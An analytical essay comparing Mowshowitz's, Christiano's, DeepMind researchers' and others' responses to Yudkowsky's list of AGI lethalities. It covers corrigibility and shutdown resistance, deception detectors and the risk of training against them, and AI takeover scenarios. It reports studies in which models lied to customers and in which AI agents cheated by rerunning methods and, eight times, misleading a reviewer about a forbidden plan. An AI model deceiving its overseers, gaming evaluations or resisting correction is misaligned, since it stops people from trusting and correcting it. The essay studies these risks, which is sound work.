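Yudkowsky reports in point 23 that MIRI failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. In point 24, he compares training an AI to be corrigible to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might make the exception hold for familiar problems, but it would probably break on new ones.

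Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks that more than 99% of people need to hear how hard this is. For everyone else, he offers a mild hope based on people who are "functionally kind of corrigible". A president, for example, may campaign hard and still leave office after losing. He thinks such people value the procedure more than its result. Losing a fair contest may also give them evidence that they ought to go, and rigging it would destroy that evidence.

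He admits this has limits. People stop accepting a procedure when the consequences look bad enough, and he asks whether a constitution must be "a little bit a suicide pact" to work at all. He also calls the resulting set of goals incoherent and expects current methods to fail in an AGI.

Anthropic has since tried something similar. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to disagree and to refuse to take part in things it finds wrong. But Anthropic asks the model not to avoid correction by lying, sabotaging work or trying to escape, partly because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. This resembles Mowshowitz's idea that being overruled is evidence of a mistake. However, people also accept defeat because they would probably lose a fight and might win next time. A very powerful AI may have neither reason, so human examples only weakly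 support his hope.

Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky thinks it would work if anyone could implement it, but Mowshowitz expects an outcome of no value even then. He doesn't explain why.

### Seeing inside the network

Mowshowitz doubts point 25, the claim that nobody knows what is going on inside large neural networks. His doubts come from conversations with Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and another person in the field. They had found that many artificial neurons "meant something", such as the presence of a curve in an image. He therefore thinks that point 17 is too strong and that researchers can sometimes verify a property inside a network, even if they don't know how to put it there.

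He also questions point 33, in which Yudkowsky calls AI thinking "utterly alien", by cleverly drawing on Yudkowsky's own point 22. If general intelligence has a simple core, as point 22 holds, then people and AIs may share it. But two minds could share a method of reasoning and nothing else, and Mowshowitz still expects AI to remain far stranger than any human culture.

In point 32, Yudkowsky argues that words show only the surface of human thought, so a powerful system trained to imitate human text would have to contain something that figures people out, and would no longer be thinking like a person. Mowshowitz replies that human minds also contain something that figures people out. A commenter answers that the AI might do this by a different method. It could then match people on familiar text but behave very differently elsewhere.

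Mowshowitz left open how far interpretability would get, but a commenter on LessWrong was less hopeful. Researchers had understood parts of how networks process images and some of the structure of small language models. To help with a dangerous AI, they would have to notice when it began to understand its operators or plan to disable them. Another commenter pointed out that a neuron linked to deception could represent either the AI's own deception or its prediction that people will notice. An AI might drop a deceptive plan in either case, but in the second it would do so only because it expected to be caught.

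Later work has partly closed this gap. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* included a pilot with two models and sixteen short scenarios. The researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal state into words, and measured how strongly it pointed to "yes, this customer is entitled". When they told the models to deny the customer's claim, the signal was about as strong as usual at the customer's question but weaker when the answer began. In the larger model, it also separated valid claims from invalid ones before the lie. So researchers can sometimes read a fact that a model is about to deny. In this pilot, though, the researchers knew which fact to look for, and they warn against treating the signal as a measure of belief or intention.

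Testing a lie detector is itself hard because researchers need examples in which they *know* that the AI is deceiving them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers training models to lie, which its researchers had hoped would provide some examples, but concludes that this doesn't solve the problem because such training changes a model's behavior more than its beliefs. It may produce a simple reflex, and a detector that catches the reflex could miss a planned deception.

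Developers could also ruin a good detector by using it in training, as Yudkowsky warns in point 27. Mowshowitz raised the idea of such training himself in 2022, while noting the risk. In his 2025 post "The Most Forbidden Technique", he argued that developers should never train an AI against the methods they use to see what it is thinking. They could still use detectors to decide which systems not to run. But as Yudkowsky says in point 26, knowing that one system is dangerous doesn't show anyone how to build a safe one.

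### Who might solve it

In point 37, Yudkowsky says that optimistic newcomers normally learn from failure, which they can't do if the first serious failure kills everyone. Mowshowitz defends the newcomers. In his experience, veterans have often run out of ideas, and they sometimes discourage a young person who is on the right track. He adds that many problems turn out to be easy once someone really tries. He agrees that a newcomer's bad safety idea could be deadly if someone switches on an AGI because of it. His ideal researcher understands why the problem looks impossible and works on it anyway.

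Yudkowsky doubts in point 39 that he can teach people to notice lethal problems for themselves. He connects this ability with security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or an attacker could break it. Mowshowitz thinks people can learn it, because he once lacked it and picked some up from Yudkowsky's examples. A commenter reported learning it during an internship but, when asked, thought it likely that the employer had selected interns with a talent for it. Neither story shows that training would work for most people, but Mowshowitz is right that few had seriously tried.

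In point 40, Yudkowsky says that paying famous geniuses $5 million each wouldn't produce great alignment work. Mowshowitz compares paying one genius that much with paying 25 people $200,000 each, which costs the same. He thinks the 25 could do more harm than good if they speed up AI, while a genius chosen for understanding the problem might at least fail harmlessly. But a genius might also have a brilliant idea for making AI more capable. Mowshowitz calls this the real crux and doesn't know which side is right.

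Mowshowitz is less impressed than Yudkowsky that nobody else wrote the list (point 41). He argues that few people in the field had written enough to do it well, and that readers would not have tolerated such contempt from anyone else. He therefore treats their silence as weak evidence about what they understood, and accepts M6 only with reservations. He also doubts points 42 and 43, which say that a surviving world would have had a written plan decades ago. Yudkowsky could pick apart almost anyone's plan for anything, he says, and humanity usually muddles through. He admits that this is little comfort, because muddling through works only if people survive their failures.

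### Whether safety research makes things worse

The harshest of Mowshowitz's ten claims (M7) is that safety research has done more harm than good by speeding up AI. He infers in *On AGI Ruin* that expanding the field is probably a bad idea unless the new people understand the problem or try to slow AGI down. He does not measure the harm or name the projects responsible.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that a capabilities researcher who moves into safety and does useless work there still slows AI progress, unless that work advances AI more than their old job did. The commenter granted that real insights into alignment might speed up AI a great deal, but thought that useless research would avoid the hard problems that lead to such insights. Another replied that a field full of useless work could mislead talented newcomers who would otherwise have done something valuable. A third said that,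 in their experience, most people who hear about the danger don't attempt research and prefer to spread the word or help slow AI down.

The first reply is convincing for people who would otherwise have built more capable AI. It doesn't cover a student who would have gone into an unrelated field, and M7 could still be true for that student.

The study by Chen and colleagues bears on Yudkowsky's claim in point 38 that the field could not recognise real progress. For the ten failures in the study, public tests could at least measure improvement. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and built on each other's results. The study also gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because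 the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The agents also cheated at times, and monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

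The tests cover only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot work on a failure that is new or too rare to have a test. Mowshowitz feared those failures most in his answer to point 13.

The study also does not test M7, because it did not examine whether safety research speeds up capabilities work. It did reject methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Someone could presumably give similar agents a test of ability instead of a test of honesty. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

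## How other researchers answered the list, and what Mowshowitz said later

Other AI safety researchers also answered Yudkowsky's list in the summer of 2022. Most shared his view that advanced AI could take power from humanity, but they rejected some premises that Mowshowitz had accepted, especially the need for a pivotal act.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano led alignment research on language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. On 19 June 2022, six days after Mowshowitz's commentary, he published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, with no argument for most of the disagreements.

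Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about more than the count suggests. He thinks powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of AI's first large effects. He also accepts that no current alignment plan is very likely to work without a lot of changes.

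Christiano's first disagreement is about the first critical try. He agrees that alignment must work on that try, but says Yudkowsky often shifts to a much stronger claim, that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and they can set standards for interpretability that they don't yet meet. Christiano worries that nothing forces a company to meet those standards, because it can build a valuable product without solving alignment. His criticism of Yudkowsky is a little unfair, since the list does allow for learning from weaker systems. Mowshowitz's view is between theirs. He expected researchers to study deception early, but he fully accepted that success with a harmless system doesn't show that a solution works (M9).

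Yudkowsky later restated his position in reply to a review of Christiano's post. He doesn't think people can solve the problem by adjusting weak, safe systems and hoping their behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He doesn't expect a solution on paper to work either. He wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before it continues.

Whether an AI's good behaviour carries over to higher intelligence depends partly on how much its intelligence increases at once. Christiano sees no foreseeable way of building AI that requires one drastic leap from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training a system as its ability grows. A safety method then only has to keep working from one model to the next, and developers can repair it before taking another step. Mowshowitz, by contrast, had agreed that safety methods for weak AGI will fail on powerful AGI (M4).

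Gradual training works well against faults that grow with ability. It works less well against an AI that would rebel only if it expected to win, because that AI could behave well through ten small improvements and rebel after the eleventh. Christiano argues that training selects against AIs that hide their abilities, because developers reward impressive work, but an AI could do impressive work and still hide its intentions.

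Christiano also rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy", or untaken opportunities, that a hostile AI might need to grow. None of these has to save the world on its own. He adds that a developer strong enough to stop every rival could also dictate a new world order, so governments would treat it as a threat to their existence. He considers a political agreement to restrict powerful computers unlikely by historical standards, but much more likely than Yudkowsky considers survival.

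Mowshowitz asked whether people, or a weak AI, could carry out a pivotal act, but he never challenged the requirement for one. If Christiano is right, the failure to find such an act matters much less. But Christiano's answer still depends on how much time there is, because many small improvements help only if they add up before someone builds a dangerous AI.

Christiano considers MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility weak evidence that none exists. He argues that society has spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concludes that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that it may be very hard. Mowshowitz had reasoned similarly about failed searches for a pivotal act, but he mostly agreed with Yudkowsky on corrigibility.

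Christiano and Mowshowitz come closest to agreeing about checking answers. Christiano writes that in almost every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. He also gives a reason, which Mowshowitz's example of Terence Tao needed, to expect AI to become brilliant at research before it becomes brilliant at manipulating people. He argues that developers will train AIs mainly for research, give them tools for it and have many of them work together, while an AI trying to win over a judge will often work alone. This is plausible for an AI trained that way, but developers also train AIs to hold conversations that people like.

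On the evolution argument, Christiano says animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers choose what to select for. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would probably have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond that range. One otherwise sympathetic commenter was unsure what such breeding would produce.

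He also disputes that only Yudkowsky could have written the list. His centre's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, describes at least ten difficulties that he considers as serious as those on Yudkowsky's list. He thinks roughly half of them overlap with Yudkowsky's. This is better evidence against M6 than Mowshowitz offered, because it is existing work rather than an explanation of why nobody else had written such a list.

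Christiano's broader complaint is that Yudkowsky is much more confident than his arguments justify. Christiano says that if twenty years of events support Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should help him predict the future better than people who lack them. Christiano offered to make competing predictions. At the time, he guessed there was a 15% chance of a "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by AI, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. A commenter thought that expecting an earlier date would leave most of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky intact, but should make Christiano expect faster change, weaker government action and less progress in interpretability.

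Another commenter, a mathematics student hoping to enter the field, had privately written a similar list of disagreements. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private and whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. The student gave several reasons, including the effort of writing a proper reply and fear for their reputation. These reasons support Mowshowitz's view that other researchers' silence is weak evidence about what they understood.

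### The DeepMind survey

On 12 August 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight of them rated how much they agreed or disagreed with each point and added anonymous comments.

They agreed most about the danger itself, including the claims that AGI will not stop at human ability (1), that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2), and that training for one goal can produce a system with another (16). They also largely agreed that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, which chooses actions for their effects on a goal (23), but some thought developers could avoid building systems that reason this way without limit. This is a more practical hope than the one in Mowshowitz's comparison with people who give up power after losing an election, because it changes the kind of system developers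 build.

Respondents disagreed most with points 6, 24, 39 and 42. They thought someone had to end the period of greatest risk, but not that a small group had to do it with one sudden act (6). One argued that most of the world would support not building a very ambitious AGI, so AI would do more good by explaining the risks or helping to design regulation. The team expected that the difficulties of corrigibility could be overcome, contrary to point 24. Most members didn't think researchers had to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress (39), or that a surviving world needed the kind of plan Yudkowsky had in mind (42).

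The team was divided on points 4, 7, 17 and 22, among others. On point 4, one respondent thought cooperation between Western AI companies was feasible and might buy enough time. On point 17, some thought interpretability could eventually verify what is inside a network. On point 22, one suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core of alignment. Mowshowitz had argued that such a core could exist but had not suggested what it might be.

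The survey's eight respondents were a subset of the team and did not speak for DeepMind. Some worked from one- or two-sentence summaries of the points. Several comments cite Christiano's reply, so the survey is not fully independent of it. The ratings also covered both whether a statement is true and whether it makes AGI more dangerous, so someone who thought a statement true but unimportant might answer "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". Disagreement on a point may therefore reflect different views of its importance rather than its truth.

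Looking back later, the survey's organiser had not repeated it but guessed that opinion had stayed about the same or moved further from Yudkowsky. The organiser had become more hopeful about global cooperation and thought AI's skill at deception lagged a bit behind its usefulness for alignment research. Chen and colleagues' work with AI agents supports the view that AI is useful for such research. The tests in which models lied to customers are a reason to be cautious about assuming that their skill at deception lags, although the tests measured how often models lied more than how skilfully.

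### Lawsen and Turner

Alex Lawsen, who was not an alignment researcher, wrote down quick reactions to points 1 to 36 in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'* (2022). Lawsen used "AFLC" to mark claims that seemed more than 50% likely but less certain than Yudkowsky thought. Lawsen was more pessimistic than Mowshowitz about weak pivotal acts and thought there were almost none. But Lawsen strongly objected to point 26, on the limits of catching a dangerous AI, arguing that proof that an AI planned to kill people might persuade the world to stop capabilities research. A DeepMind respondent made much the same point. This objection is convincing, because a discovery that solves no technical problem can still give researchers more time to solve one.

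Lawsen also described often deciding in these debates that a claim was probably true, then hearing more reasons to believe it was probably true but none that justified near-certainty. Mowshowitz's reservations about the deadline and pivotal acts are of the same kind.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected that the list misdescribes how learning systems come to value things. Turner helped develop shard theory, which holds that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. A learner therefore develops many separate values and need not end up wanting the reward itself. On this view, evolution could not have made people value reproductive success directly, because our ancestors never thought in those terms, so rewards could not strengthen such thoughts.

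A commenter under Christiano's post used the theory to dispute point 19, which is about making an AI care about more than its sensor data. The commenter argued that the human genome seems to do something like this with fairly crude rewards. People reliably come to care about other people and animals, and a child who learns that animals are made of cells still likes them. Another commenter replied that developers have to choose *which* things an AI cares about, and that human development doesn't show how to do that. The first commenter seemed to accept the distinction. The example shows that learning can produce values about the real world, but developers would still need a way to control which values it produces.

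### How the answers compare

The table covers eight points on which the differences are easiest to see.

| Point | Mowshowitz, June 2022 | Christiano | DeepMind respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: the world can't avoid AGI, and rivals catch up within two years | Doubts the two years | Thinks restraint is difficult but possible; doesn't discuss the two years | Divided |
| 6: someone must perform a pivotal act | Accepts | Rejects | Among the points with most disagreement |
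| 7: no weak pivotal act exists | Hopes for one nobody has found | Rejects the idea of a pivotal act; expects AI to help before it is catastrophically dangerous | Divided |
| 13: many problems appear only in dangerous systems | Expects deception early; fears problems nobody can foresee | Thinks researchers can study deception in advance | Divided; some would seek out early examples |
| 22: alignment has no simple core | Thinks one could exist | Gives no direct answer | Divided |
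| 23: corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals | Agrees, with a mild hope | Considers MIRI's failure weak evidence | Among the points with most agreement |
| 30: people can't check an output powerful enough to save the world | Unconvinced | Thinks it is probably wrong | Divided |
| 42: a surviving world would already have a plan | Doubts it | Rejects it | Among the points with most disagreement |

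Everyone in the table takes the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. Mowshowitz is closest to Yudkowsky because he also accepts that a pivotal act is needed, that current safety methods will fail once AI is highly capable, and that most safety research is useless. Christiano agrees that many safety projects miss the hard problems, but he expects ordinary research to teach people a lot. Mowshowitz is closer to the critics on checking and plans, and in being unwilling to treat an unproven claim as certain.

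### Mowshowitz on Yudkowsky's book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die, and it calls for an international ban. Mowshowitz reviewed it very favourably but said he would put "probably" before "dies".

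"Probably" implies a chance of more than one half, conditional on someone building a superintelligence in circumstances like today's. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz's reply to other reviewers, gives no percentage for this risk or for the overall probability of doom. In it, he calls Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, overconfident, and he thinks alignment is somewhat easier than they do.

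Clara Collier objected to this sort of endorsement in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She names Mowshowitz among the prominent bloggers who recommended the book although they were much less certain of its main claim. She replies that the details matter because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and policies. For example, the book proposes forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier argues that this proposal follows from specific beliefs, such as the belief that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that other systems can't hold in check.

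Mowshowitz answers that the authors should ask for what they think is necessary, though he doesn't endorse it. He would rather prepare the means to agree on and enforce a treaty in case the world needs one. His position is consistent, since a reader can accept that the danger is grave without accepting a particular remedy. But Collier is right that the choice between a ban and milder measures depends on the details, as Mowshowitz's own preference for milder measures shows.

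They also disagreed about whether the book's argument depends on a sudden leap in ability. Collier argues that steady progress would give people more than one chance to align a superintelligence. According to her, Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast leap. Mowshowitz agrees with Yudkowsky, and thinks even "slow" progress is so fast that people effectively get one chance, although they get many clear warnings before it. Collier stood by her view in the comments. The dispute resembles Christiano's first disagreement, because warnings help only if people learn from them and act in time.

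Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, made a statistical objection. He said the book's fictional takeover requires a series of unlikely events, and that their combined probability is very small. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story tries many plans and needs only some of them to work. An invented example shows how much this matters. If a takeover needs five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is

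0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

If the AI instead has five independent plans, each with only a 30% chance, and needs just one to succeed, the chance is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

Real plans would not be fully independent, since one discovery by the defenders could ruin several of them. Mowshowitz's reply is still correct about the structure of the story, but it doesn't show how likely any plan is to work.

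### Which doubts he kept

Mowshowitz changed his view most on what people can do before the first critical try. In 2022 he fully accepted that methods for weak systems would fail on powerful ones. In *More Reactions*, he calls the time people get with AIs whose ability falls between a "village idiot" and Einstein a major source of hope, and says that even months could do a lot if people used them well. This brings his view closer to Christiano's. But in the same month he wrote that an AI good enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous, which limits how much help people could safely get from one.

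He also became more hopeful about ordinary measures. In 2022 he hoped for an unknown pivotal act. By 2025 he thought that changes much smaller than a worldwide ban could make a real difference. He did not say whether he still hoped for a pivotal act.

In 2022 Mowshowitz felt unable to judge how far interpretability research would get, but in 2025 he wrote that it had made some progress, though not much. He also defended the book's comparisons with evolution against the philosopher William MacAskill, who considered them poor. His earlier doubt was only about whether evolution shows that alignment has no simple core, so it is consistent with this defense.

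*More Reactions* contains nothing about that core, the two-year deadline or his hope that an AI might accept being overruled. He did comment on a related question that September, saying that one of the harder steps in the book's story was for a single AI to gain a large lead over its rivals. In 2022 he had thought a leading company might stay ahead for more than two years.
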